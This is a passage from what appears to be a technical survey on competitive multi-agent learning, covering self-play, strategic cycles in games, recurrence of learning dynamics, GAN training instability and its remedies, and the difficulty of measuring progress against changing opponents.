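Shorter games explain part of the difference in the attacker's behavior. An attacker facing random defenders won in 14 steps on average, compared with 83 when both sides learned, so it had less time to try different tactics. But even per step, it used flanking and tandem attacks only about a quarter as often. The tandem count is also broad, because it includes any unit placed in a lane one step after another unit, even if the front unit doesn't shield the one behind.

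In Hill's experiment, each side's development stalled when the other did not adapt. Hill concludes that mutual adaptation produces the tactics, but the side that did not adapt had never learned to play. The experiment shows that an agent learns little from an incompetent opponent, much as Pollack and Blair found with their fixed weak backgammon player. It does not show whether a competent opponent must also keep adapting for the other side to improve. Testing this would require training an attacker, freezing it, and seeing how far new defenders could get against it.

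When both sides learned, the defenders' survival time rose overall but with large dips. Hill suggests that each dip marks the discovery of a new attack, although the published curve illustrates the pattern and does not plot data from a single run. In Hill's account, flanking forces the defenders to spread out, spreading out exposes them to tandem attacks, and tandem attacks force them to gather again. Hill welcomes this continuous cycle because the defenders need to remember any tactic that may return.

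The same description could also fit cycling. The high rates for all four tactics at the end of training suggest that the agents had kept several answers available, which counts against the simplest form of cycling. But the study includes no matches between late defenders and early attackers, so it doesn't show whether the defenders had become stronger overall.

### Hide-and-seek with a pretrained model

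*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, October 2026) returned to hide-and-seek using GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that had already learned about objects, tools and geometry from web data. One hider prepared the scene and then handed over to one seeker. Each saw the world only as generated first-person images and acted by writing short programs. After every round of five games, each side reviewed its own play and added lessons to a written playbook for the next round.

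Hiders built a shelter by round 4, within about 20 games, and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10, within about 50. The 2019 agents needed about 25 million and 100 million games. Chi and colleagues present this as a substantial gain in learning efficiency, but they warn against treating the figures as a direct ratio. The earlier agents started from random networks and had to discover what a ramp was for, while GPT-6 Astra mainly had to learn how to carry out an idea it already had, and its training data may have included accounts of the 2019 experiment. Its task was harder in one respect, because it did not receive the exact positions of visible objects, as the earlier agents did.

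It is harder to tell how much competition contributed here than in any of the earlier experiments, because Chi and colleagues report no hide-and-seek run without a learning opponent. They used the same cycle of practice and note-taking in four worlds with no rival, and results improved there too. Two cars that had to swap ends of a one-lane bridge took 71 seconds in the first round and 41 in the fourth. A wheel loader moving rocks scored 30 out of 100 in the first round, 0 in the second and 90.9 in the fourth. With only one attempt per round, luck may account for some of these changes, but they suggest that a pretrained model can improve by reviewing its own failures, even without a competitor. A run of hide-and-seek in which only the hider kept a playbook would help to show how much an improving seeker contributes.

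## Transitive and cyclic games, and why self-play can go in circles

Baker and colleagues did not report matches between their late hide-and-seek agents and their early ones. Such matches would be unnecessary if the agents could simply be ranked by skill, but if the game resembled rock-paper-scissors, the early agents might win. Balduzzi and colleagues formalized this distinction in 2019.

### A game as a function of two agents

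They treat a game as a function *φ* that takes two agents, *v* and *w*, and returns a number. The number is positive if *v* tends to beat *w*, negative if *v* tends to lose, and zero if they are even. The function must satisfy one condition:

*φ*(*v*, *w*) = −*φ*(*w*, *v*)

Mathematicians call such a function antisymmetric, meaning that whatever one agent wins, the other loses. If *v* beats *w* in 70% of games, for instance, we can set *φ*(*v*, *w*) to 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so *φ*(*w*, *v*) is −0.2.

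Here *v* and *w* each stand for a whole agent, such as the full list of weights in a neural network, not a single move. The function therefore depends on the networks as well as the rules of play, so chess between small networks and chess between large ones count as different games, and one may contain more strategic cycles than the other.

The condition also requires both sides to choose from the same set of agents. Hide-and-seek does not directly meet this requirement because hiders and seekers have different roles, and Balduzzi and colleagues leave such contests out of their analysis. A researcher can make hide-and-seek fit by having every agent play both roles and adding up the results, but the total then doesn't separate skill at hiding from skill at seeking.

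### Why self-play works when skill is one number

In the strictest sense, a game is transitive if every agent has a rating *f* and the payoff is the difference between the two ratings:

*φ*(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*)

Changing the opponent shifts every *v*'s payoff by the same amount, so the same *v* is best against every opponent. A learner could therefore train against one fixed opponent forever without doing any worse.

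Win rates cannot behave quite like this, because they stop at 100%. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore define a wider class, monotonic games, in which the payoff depends on the rating difference through an increasing function σ:

*φ*(*v*, *w*) = σ(*f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*))

The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, assumes a game of this kind. It puts the probability that *v* beats *w* at 1/(1 + e^(−α(*f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*)))), where α > 0 sets the scale of the ratings. Subtracting one half turns this probability into a payoff. Equal ratings give each player a 50% chance of winning. As the gap widens, the curve flattens out towards 100% for the higher-rated player and 0% for the lower-rated one.

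The flat ends matter because neural networks learn by following the gradient, which combines the direction of change in the weights that raises the payoff fastest with how steeply the payoff rises in that direction. In a monotonic game, the direction is always the one that raises *f* fastest, and the opponent affects only the steepness. Under Elo's formula, the steepness is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the agent's chance of winning. This product is 0.25 in an even match, 0.09 when the agent wins 90% of the time, and about 0.01 when it wins 99%. An agent that wins or loses 99% of its games therefore gets about one twenty-fifth of the learning signal it would get from an equal, a loss of signal known as disengagement.

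Self-play avoids the problem by matching the agent with an opponent of nearly equal strength, so *P* stays close to one half. Each successful step also raises *f*, so the agent improves against every opponent.

### Cyclic games, and the theorem that joins the two

A game is cyclic if every agent's results average out to zero over all possible opponents:

∫ *φ*(*v*, *w*) d*w* = 0 for every *v*

*Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives a version for a finite number of agents, with a sum in place of the integral. Rock scores +1 against scissors, −1 against paper and 0 against itself. Its total is zero, as are the totals for paper and scissors. Wins against some opponents are balanced by losses to others, so no agent is better than any other overall.

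Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. An agent's rating is its average payoff against all agents. When two agents play, the difference between their ratings is the transitive part of the payoff, and the rest is the cyclic part.

Suppose A beats B in 55% of games, A beats C in 55%, and B beats C in 80%. The table gives each result in percentage points above 50%.

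| Match | Actual margin | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +5 | −5 | +10 |
| A against C | +5 | +15 | −10 |
| B against C | +30 | +20 | +10 |

In the last column, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all by ten points. But the game itself has no strategic cycle, because A beats everyone. B still gets the highest rating because it beats C so heavily. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) uses cases like this one to show that players can have a clear order of strength even when their margins don't add up as Elo's formula requires. A sizeable cyclic part is therefore a reason to look for strategic cycles, but it doesn't prove that there are any.

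The split also depends on which agents are in the pool. If more copies of C join, B's rating rises relative to A's, even though the results between A and B stay the same.

### The disc game

The disc game is about as simple as a cyclic game can be. Every agent is a point on or inside a circle of radius 1, and the payoff is

*φ*(*v*, *w*) = *v*₁*w*₂ − *v*₂*w*₁

where the subscripts mark the horizontal and vertical coordinates. Geometrically, *v* beats any opponent that lies less than half a turn ahead of it anticlockwise, and loses to any that lies less than half a turn behind. The margin is largest when the two are a quarter turn apart and both are on the rim. For each opponent there is another at the opposite point of the disc that gives exactly the opposite result, so every agent's average is zero. Three agents spaced evenly around the rim play rock-paper-scissors.

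If self-play starts at (1, 0), the payoff to *v* against that opponent is −*v*₂, which is largest at (0, −1). Against (0, −1), the payoff is −*v*₁, which is largest at (−1, 0). Each best response is the opponent's point rotated 90 degrees clockwise.

| Agent | Point | Payoff against its predecessor | Payoff against the first agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | – | – |
| 2 | (0, −1) | +1 | +1 |
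| 3 | (−1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |

Every agent beats its predecessor by 1, the largest margin the game allows, but the third only ties with the first, the fourth loses to it, and the fifth is identical to it. An agent that takes small steps towards beating its current self, instead of jumping to the best response, also circles, moving slightly outwards with each step.

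Self-play can even make an agent worse. An agent's exploitability is the most that any opponent can win against it, which in the disc game equals the agent's distance from the centre. The agent at the centre ties with everyone, so its exploitability is zero and it is the game's equilibrium. Suppose self-play starts at (0.1, 0), where exploitability is only 0.1. The first best response is (0, −1), on the rim. That agent and every later one have an exploitability of 1, the highest in the game, even though each beats the agent it trained against.

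A researcher who looked at too few agents could miss the cycles. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a set of agents in the disc game forms a cycle only if the centre lies inside the shape that the agents span. If they all lie on one side of the centre, they have a strict order from best to worst. The first two agents in the table, for example, look like a weaker agent and a stronger one. Similarly, Balduzzi and colleagues point out that somebody who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was the better move.

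Balduzzi and colleagues also ran self-play in two less artificial games. In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly spreads ten coins over three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. An allocation of 4, 3 and 3 beats 6, 2 and 2, which beats 5, 5 and 0, which in turn beats 4, 3 and 3. With the same training budget, the final agent from self-play did worse than the output of three methods that trained against a stored population. That comparison was uneven because it matched one agent against whole sets of agents. When self-play was judged by all the agents it had produced, it came out slightly ahead of two of the three rival methods in Blotto. It still finished last in the second game, which is a smoother relative of Blotto. So at least in Blotto, self-play had found useful strategies that its final agent no longer had.

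### Four things that go by the name of cycling

Writers on self-play often use "cycles" for any of four things. A strategic cycle is a fact about the game. Cycling is a fact about the learner, which keeps returning to strategies it had left. Failure to converge means only that the learner never settles on one policy. Forgetting means that an agent does worse against some old opponent than an earlier version of it did. The four can come apart:

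| Learner | Strategic cycle in the game | Learner cycles | Learner never settles | Learner forgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the best response to the last move in rock-paper-scissors | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Plays each move a third of the time in rock-paper-scissors | yes | no | no | no |
| Climbs a ladder of skill that has no top | no | no | yes | no |
| Climbs a ladder, loses some skill late in training and stays there | no | no | no | yes |

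The third learner shows that failure to converge is not a reliable sign of a problem, because a learner that keeps improving forever never converges either.

An agent trained by self-play can forget how to beat earlier opponents for two different reasons. The first is that its only task is to beat the latest opponent. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post about the company's program for the video game StarCraft II, describes an agent that may keep improving and yet forget how to beat a previous version of itself, and gives rock-paper-scissors as the example. In that game, a learner that plays paper will switch to scissors when its latest opponent plays paper, because scissors beats paper. A perfect memory of every earlier game would not prevent this as long as the task stayed the same. The learner needs different opponents or a different learning rule. The second reason is that training a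 neural network on new situations can overwrite weights that it needed for old ones. A larger network might help with this second problem, but not with the first.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), the scientific account of the same program, reports a measurement of forgetting. The researchers trained agents on a single map with several ways of choosing opponents, and recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. This was 46% with plain self-play and 69% with opponents drawn evenly from all past versions. However, the self-play agent was stronger against a separate set of test opponents, with an Elo rating of 1,519 compared with 1,143 for the other.

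In a monotonic game, an agent that lost ground to an old opponent would have a lower rating and would do worse against everybody. In StarCraft II, however, one agent could forget more than another and still be stronger against the test opponents. Forgetting is therefore evidence that a game has a cyclic part, or that the network is overwriting what it had learned, but it does not show that training has stalled. The StarCraft II runs also used records of human games, so they do not show how much an agent trained only by self-play would forget.

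### Learners with a long memory still circle

The learner in the disc game responds only to its latest opponent. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that a large family of learners that take all past play into account also fails to settle down.

In this family, each player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far. It then plays the mixture of actions that maximises total payoff minus a penalty, called the regulariser, for concentrating on a few actions. The penalty keeps the player exploring. With the best-known penalty, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of that action's total. Computer scientists call this rule multiplicative weights, and biologists use the same equations, called replicator dynamics, to model natural selection.

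These learners have a strong guarantee about regret, which is how much more per unit of time a player would have earned by always using the single strategy that was best in hindsight. In the version that Mertikopoulos and colleagues study, where play changes continuously rather than in steps, regret is at most a constant divided by the time elapsed. It therefore shrinks toward zero as play continues, whatever the opponent does.

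Matching pennies shows what happens when two of them meet. Each player shows heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. At equilibrium both show heads half the time. Suppose instead that the first player shows heads 80% of the time and the second 50%. Tails now earns more for the second player, whose share of heads falls. The first player follows towards tails, and the second then turns back towards heads. Under multiplicative weights, the two shares of heads pass through these values:

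| Moment | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 50% |
| After a quarter of the circuit | 50% | 20% |
| Half | 20% | 50% |
| Three quarters | 50% | 80% |
| Full circuit | 80% | 50% |

The players never get any closer to the equilibrium because the product *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*), where *p* and *q* are their shares of heads, stays constant throughout play. It starts at 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.04, whereas at the equilibrium it would be 0.0625.

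The general proof uses a quantity like this one for every learner in the family. It covers two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, and the two players may use different penalties. Because the quantity stays constant, the differences between the running totals cannot grow without limit. Mertikopoulos and colleagues then show that a small cloud of starting points may stretch and bend during play, but its volume never shrinks, so it cannot collapse onto a single point. Together, these two properties imply that from almost any start, the players come back as close as one likes to where they began, infinitely often. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890, while studying the motion of three bodies under gravity, that any system with these properties returns in this way.

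If no equilibrium uses all the actions, the players gradually stop using those that appear in no equilibrium and then keep shifting among the rest. They are certain to settle down only when the game has a single equilibrium and no player randomises in it.

### What the averages hide

Over a full circuit of matching pennies, each player shows heads half the time, which is the equilibrium. More generally, in any two-player zero-sum game, if both players' regret shrinks to zero, their average play over time approaches an equilibrium. Similarly, in the disc game, the average of the four points that self-play visits is the centre. The average of the agents in a self-play run may therefore be an equilibrium even though no single agent is close to it.

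The difference is large for a player who has to play today. At the start of the circuit, an opponent who always showed tails would beat the first player in 80% of games. To use the average instead, a programmer could store every version of the agent and draw one at random before each game, but this is awkward when each version is a large neural network. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) notes that deep networks are inherently difficult to average over time.

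Computers also learn in steps, which turns the closed loops of the continuous version into outward spirals. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) showed in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that when the equilibrium uses every action, the step-by-step rule moves away from it. Cheung (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* that with any fixed step size, play ends up at the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* describes step-by-step learners whose average play comes close to equilibrium, and closer with smaller steps, even though their actual play spirals away from it.

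### Changing the learning rule

These results concern particular learning methods, and other methods behave differently in the same games. Perolat and colleagues first extended the recurrence result to games with several moves and hidden information, such as poker. They then changed the reward so that each player is also penalised for favouring an action more than a reference policy does, and rewarded when its opponent does so. With this change, the players' actual policies converge without averaging.

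However, they converge to the equilibrium of the altered game, which differs slightly from the original equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues correct for this by making the solution the new reference policy and solving the game again. Each round brings the solution closer to the original equilibrium, and the sequence converges to it.

Other researchers have kept the reward the same but changed how players use it. In "optimistic" methods, a player treats its latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones, and so responds to where the opponent's strategy is heading. According to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), optimistic forms of gradient learning converge in actual play in zero-sum games, though nobody yet fully understands how fast they can converge at best. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) cites a proof that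 optimistic multiplicative weights, which also converges, can take arbitrarily long to do so.

### How far the argument reaches

In the disc game, an agent can beat every predecessor by the largest possible margin without improving. The recurrence theorem shows that a learner may never settle, even if it has a long memory and its results look excellent in hindsight. Both results hold for well-programmed agents with ample computing power.

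Neither result establishes how much of any real contest is cyclic. The theorem of Balduzzi and colleagues splits every game into a transitive part and a cyclic part, but it doesn't specify how large each part is. If the cyclic part is tiny, self-play might run for a very long time before the cycles made any practical difference.

A player can also reach an equilibrium without mastering the game. Balduzzi and colleagues imagine a rich game with an added move that always forces a tie. A player who used it every time would be at equilibrium immediately, but would know nothing about the game's other strategies and counter-strategies. Similarly, the agent at the centre of the disc never loses, but it never takes advantage of a weak opponent.

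A learner can also cycle and improve at once. Suppose that agents in the disc game also have a skill level that adds directly to their payoff, and that each new agent has 0.1 more skill than the last. The fourth agent still loses to the first, now by 0.7, and the eighth loses by 0.3. From the ninth onwards, every agent beats the first, even though the sequence still cycles through the same four points of the disc. But if the gains in skill start at 0.1 and halve each time, they never total more than 0.2, and every fourth agent loses to the first for as long as training continues.

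## Generative adversarial networks as two-player training that need not converge

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other so that one learns to produce realistic images or other data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) and compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police. GAN training often cycles, much as self-play does in the disc game. Researchers understand the causes unusually well because they can work out the simplest cases by hand.

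### The two players and their equilibrium

The generator, *G*, turns a list of random numbers *z* into an image *G*(*z*). The discriminator, *D*, takes an image *x* and outputs *D*(*x*), its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Both networks train on a single payoff:

min_*G* max_*D* *V*(*D*, *G*) = E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

The first term is an average over real images and the second an average over generated ones. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise *V* by giving real images high probabilities and generated images low ones, and it adjusts the generator to lower *V*.

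For any fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs *p*_data/(*p*_data + *p*_g), where *p*_data and *p*_g measure how common an image is among real and generated images. An image three times as common among real images as among generated ones therefore gets 0.75. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that against this best discriminator, the payoff reaches its minimum, −log 4, only when the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data exactly. The discriminator then outputs one half for every image, and neither network can gain by changing alone.

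Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this equilibrium, but their proof assumes that the discriminator becomes optimal before each generator update and that training can adjust the distribution of generated images directly. In practice, training adjusts the weights of a network, and they updated the discriminator only once per generator update. Goodfellow acknowledges in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that the proofs therefore do not apply to real GANs.

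Disengagement can also occur in GANs. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises generated images and may give them only a 1% chance of being real. The payoff then hardly changes when the generator improves slightly. To fix this, Goodfellow and colleagues train the generator to maximise log *D*(*G*(*z*)) instead, which doesn't change the equilibrium. When the discriminator gives an image a 1% chance of being real, this makes the learning signal 99 times as strong.

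### Three ways to play the same game

Suppose one player controls a number *x*, the other controls *y*, and the payoff is *xy*. The first player wants a low payoff and the second a high one. The equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0, because when either number is zero, changing the other doesn't affect the payoff.

The payoff changes with *x* at the rate *y*, and with *y* at the rate *x*. If both players follow these gradients at the same time with a step size of 0.1, the updates are:

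*x*_new = *x* − 0.1*y*

*y*_new = *y* + 0.1*x*

Squaring both lines and adding them gives *x*_new² + *y*_new² = 1.01(*x*² + *y*²), because the *xy* terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √1.01, or about 1.005, and after 100 steps the distance has grown by about 64%. For a step size η, the factor is √(1 + η²), which is greater than one for any nonzero η, so a smaller step slows the outward spiral but doesn't stop it.

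If the players instead take turns, so that the second responds to the first player's new number, *x*² + *y*² − 0.1*xy* stays exactly constant. The players therefore move around a slightly flattened circle centered on the equilibrium, without escaping or converging to it.

Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, proposed the optimistic version for GANs. Each player doubles its current gradient and subtracts the previous one, which amounts to assuming that the gradient will keep changing as it just did:

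*x*_new = *x* − 0.2*y* + 0.1*y*_previous

*y*_new = *y* + 0.2*x* − 0.1*x*_previous

With these updates, the players spiral inwards. The table shows the distance from equilibrium for players who start at a distance of 1.

| Update rule | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 | 12.0 |
| Alternating | between 0.98 and 1.03 | between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Optimistic | 0.61 | 0.08 |

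These results extend to payoffs in which *x* and *y* are lists of numbers combined by a matrix. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that optimistic players end up near the equilibrium, and that smaller steps bring them closer. *Interaction Matters* (2018) strengthened this by proving that, when the matrix is square and invertible, a suitable fixed step size makes their distance from the equilibrium shrink exponentially to zero. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) showed that another method, extrapolation, also converges. Each player computes a trial step, then moves from its original position using the gradient at the trial point.

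When the players update simultaneously, their average position does not approach the equilibrium, although averaging worked for learners in matching pennies. The players spiral outward so fast that the average of their first 1,000 positions is about 1.4 from equilibrium, farther than where they started. The usual guarantee for averages requires the players' numbers to stay within fixed limits, and *x* and *y* have no limits. With alternating updates, the average does approach the equilibrium.

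### A GAN with two adjustable numbers

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, built a GAN almost as simple as the *xy* game. In their Dirac-GAN, every real data point is the number 0, and the generator always outputs a single number, θ. The discriminator gives any number *x* the score ψ*x*, where a high score marks it as fake. Training can adjust only θ and the slope ψ. The payoff, which the generator minimises and the discriminator maximises, is

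*L*(θ, ψ) = *f*(ψθ) + *f*(0), with *f*(*t*) = −log(1 + e^(−*t*))

Both θ and ψ are zero at equilibrium. The slope of *f* at zero is one half, so near equilibrium the game behaves like the *xy* game with steps half as large.

Suppose the generator starts at a positive θ. The discriminator increases ψ so that positive numbers look more fake, which pushes θ down towards the real data. But ψ keeps rising as long as θ is positive, so it is largest when θ reaches 0, and θ moves past the correct answer. The discriminator then reverses its slope, and the same thing happens from the other side.

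With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ², the squared distance from equilibrium, never changes, so the two networks circle the equilibrium forever. Simultaneous updates move them further from it at any step size. In simulations by Mescheder and colleagues, alternating updates produced stable loops. Even a generator that starts out matching the real data can drift away, because nothing makes the discriminator flatten its slope once the fakes are perfect.

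Other researchers had already proved that ordinary GAN training converges from starting points near the equilibrium if the data are spread smoothly over all possible values. Natural images probably do not meet this condition, because most arrangements of pixels look like noise and realistic pictures occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images. The discriminator's output can slope steeply away from that thin set without misclassifying any real picture, just as it can slope at 0 in the Dirac-GAN.

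### Penalties that stop the circling

One remedy is to penalise the discriminator's slope. Mescheder and colleagues studied two such penalties. R1 is the average squared slope of the discriminator's score at real images, multiplied by γ/2, where γ sets the penalty's strength. R2 is the same quantity computed at generated images. In the Dirac-GAN, both reduce to γψ²/2.

The motion near equilibrium then depends on two numbers, called eigenvalues:

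−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1/4)

A negative real part means that the networks approach equilibrium, and an imaginary part means that they circle it.

| Penalty strength γ | Eigenvalues | Motion with very small steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5*i* | circles forever |
| 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.4*i* | spirals inwards |
| 1 | −0.5, twice | approaches without circling |
| 2 | −0.13 and −1.87 | approaches without circling, but slowly |

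Adding random noise to both real and generated data has a similar effect. The two sets then overlap, so a discriminator with a steep slope makes confident mistakes.

Two popular alternatives, the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) and a variant called WGAN-GP, failed to converge in the Dirac-GAN. WGAN limits how steep the discriminator can be. As θ crosses zero, the best slope jumps from one limit to the other, and the discriminator cannot reach it in a fixed number of updates. WGAN-GP penalises slopes that differ from one, even though the equilibrium slope is zero. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP has worked well in practice, so a GAN may produce good images without converging.

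They proved that R1 and R2 make much more general GANs converge if training starts close enough to equilibrium and the generator can reproduce the data. They also tried R1 on photographs from 1,000 categories and on large portraits of celebrities. Without a penalty, training soon produced a narrow range of images, while R1 kept training stable.

### Mode collapse and jumping between modes

Researchers call this loss of variety "mode collapse". A mode is a cluster of similar data, such as pictures of the digit 7. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator's best response is to produce only the image the discriminator rates most likely to be real. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, and the generator switches to another. Metz, Poole and colleagues compare this pursuit to rock-paper-scissors in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016).

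In one demonstration, the data formed eight clusters in a circle. Under ordinary training, the generator covered only one cluster at a time and moved around the circle. It could produce data from any of the clusters at some point in training, but no single version of it could produce data from all eight.

Unrolling updates the generator according to how the discriminator would respond. Before each generator update, the program simulates several discriminator updates and calculates how a change in the generator would affect them. The generator then gains less from placing all its samples on one cluster, because the simulated discriminator learns to reject them. With ten simulated updates, the generator soon covered all eight clusters.

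Giving the discriminator extra real updates would not be equivalent, because the generator would train against a better-trained discriminator, but its gradient would still be computed with that discriminator held fixed.

Metz and colleagues also used images of three stacked handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. They made the discriminator smaller than the generator and counted how many combinations the generator produced.

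| Discriminator size relative to generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Ten steps of unrolling helped in both cases, but doubling the size of the discriminator helped more. A single step made the larger discriminator's result worse, which suggests that a little unrolling is not always better than none. Each simulated update also takes computing time, so unrolling is slow for large networks.

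### Learning speeds and optimism in practice

Another method, which needs less computation, is to let one network learn faster. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) gives the discriminator and generator separate learning rates and proves that training converges to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither network can gain by a small change to itself alone. Intuitively, a fast discriminator stays close to its best response, so training the generator is more like solving an ordinary optimisation problem.

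Mescheder and colleagues point out that the proof assumes that the best discriminator changes smoothly as the generator changes. In the Dirac-GAN, there is no best discriminator unless θ is zero, because a steeper slope always does better. Separate learning rates did not help there, and they do not help in the *xy* game either. If the players use step sizes *a* and *b*, simultaneous play still spirals outwards, growing by a factor of √(1 + *ab*) per step once the axes are rescaled to make the spiral round.

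Daskalakis and colleagues compared optimistic training with other remedies for cycling in a small WGAN that had to learn the average of a dataset. Momentum, a WGAN-GP penalty and extra discriminator updates all made the cycles smaller, with extra updates helping most, but none of them removed the cycles. Optimistic training converged to the correct average.

They then trained larger WGANs to generate short DNA sequences. They drew the 40,000 training sequences from a known distribution, so they could measure exactly how far each generator was from it. Over 50 runs for each method and learning rate, optimistic methods came closer than ordinary ones. On small photographs, an optimistic version of Adam, a standard training rule, also scored better on image quality than Adam.

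Optimistic training worked better with one discriminator update per generator update than with five. Optimism relies on the opponent's next move resembling its last, and five updates are harder to predict than one. A remedy that makes one network learn faster can therefore interfere with a remedy that relies on forecasts. The proofs for optimism also cover only games like *xy*, while a GAN's payoff depends on the weights of deep networks in a much more complicated way.

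### A simpler GAN in 2025

GANs have kept their reputation for being hard to train, and many designs contain a collection of poorly understood tricks. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, argue that a better payoff makes the tricks unnecessary. They combined the R1 and R2 penalties with a "relativistic" payoff, which judges each generated image by comparison with a real one:

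*L* = E[*f*(*D*(*G*(*z*)) − *D*(*x*))]

With the original payoff, the generator can do well by moving all its images just across a single boundary between "fake" and "real", even if the images are all alike. Pairing each generated image with a real one creates a boundary near every real image, so the generator no longer benefits from ignoring some kinds of image.

Huang and colleagues tested the parts separately on the 1,000 combinations of stacked digits.

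| Payoff | R1 only | R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | training diverged | 693 combinations |
| Relativistic | training diverged | all 1,000 combinations |

The failures with R1 show the limits of a proof of local convergence. Huang and colleagues proved that the relativistic payoff converges with either penalty if training starts close enough to equilibrium, but a new generator starts far away. R1 flattens the discriminator only around real images, and the discriminator's slope around generated images exploded. Changing the strength of the penalty by a factor of 1,000 did not help. Unstable training and missed combinations often occur together, but the original payoff with both penalties trained stably and still missed 307 combinations.

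To judge more realistic images, researchers need a score from outside the game. The discriminator's output is ambiguous, since a value of one half may mean that the generator is perfect or that the discriminator is poor. The most common outside score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which the two time-scale paper introduced. It passes real and generated images through a fixed image classifier and measures how far apart the statistics of their extracted features are, so a lower FID is better.

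Huang and colleagues started with StyleGAN2, a GAN for generating faces. Removing its special features raised the FID from 7.5 to 12.5. The new payoff lowered it to 11.7, and a more modern network design then lowered it to 7.0. Most of the improvement therefore came from the network, although they credit the stable payoff with making the redesign possible.

After longer training and tuning, their model, R3GAN, reached an FID of 2.75 on faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. It also did well against diffusion models, which train without an opponent and create an image by gradually removing noise. On small ImageNet images, R3GAN scored 2.09 and EDM, a strong diffusion model, scored 2.23. R3GAN runs its network once per image, while EDM ran its 79 times. But R3GAN covered slightly less of the variety in the data than many diffusion models do, and Huang and colleagues had not tested it on larger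 ImageNet images or on generating pictures from text. Their results show that GAN training can be stable and competitive at modest scale, but not whether it remains so in the largest image generators.

FID may overrate GANs that use a classifier trained on ImageNet inside the discriminator, because FID relies on a similar classifier. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that using such a classifier can improve a model's FID without making its images look better to people. StyleGAN-XL, which uses one, scored 1.52 on the small ImageNet images, so its lead over R3GAN may partly reflect the overlap between the two classifiers.

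### How far the comparison with self-play goes

The *xy* game is another case where a different learning rule can stop the circling. GAN researchers could also design their penalties around a known property of the solution. When the generator is perfect, the discriminator has nothing to distinguish, so it should be flat around the data. Someone training an agent for StarCraft II has no comparable description of the equilibrium strategy. The method of Perolat and colleagues also alters the payoff to stop cycling, but it has to keep replacing its reference policy because nobody knows the right one in advance.

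The theory of Balduzzi and colleagues does not cover GANs or hide-and-seek because the players have different roles, as they also do in challenger-solver training. A generator cannot play a copy of itself, so an early generator cannot be matched directly against a late one. The generator that moved around the eight clusters still cycled in the full sense, since it kept returning to outputs it had abandoned.

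The greatest difference is that a GAN has a fixed target. The real images do not change when the generator improves, and researchers can compare its output with them at any time. Once the generator matches the data, the discriminator has nothing left to learn and training against it no longer improves the generator. That is the goal in image generation, but in an autocurriculum it would mean that competition had stopped producing new abilities.

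## Measuring progress when scores depend on the opponent

An agent that learns by competing has no fixed standard to be compared with, unlike a GAN, whose outputs can be compared with real data. The agent's score depends on its opponents, and in self-play the opponents change whenever the agent does.

### The Red Queen effect

Suppose that simulated predators catch half their prey in generation 100 and still catch half in generation 1,000. The catch rate doesn't show whether both sides improved equally, stood still, or cycled through several strategies and returned to where they began. This is the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen introduced the term in 1973 for species that must keep adapting to hold their own against competitors.

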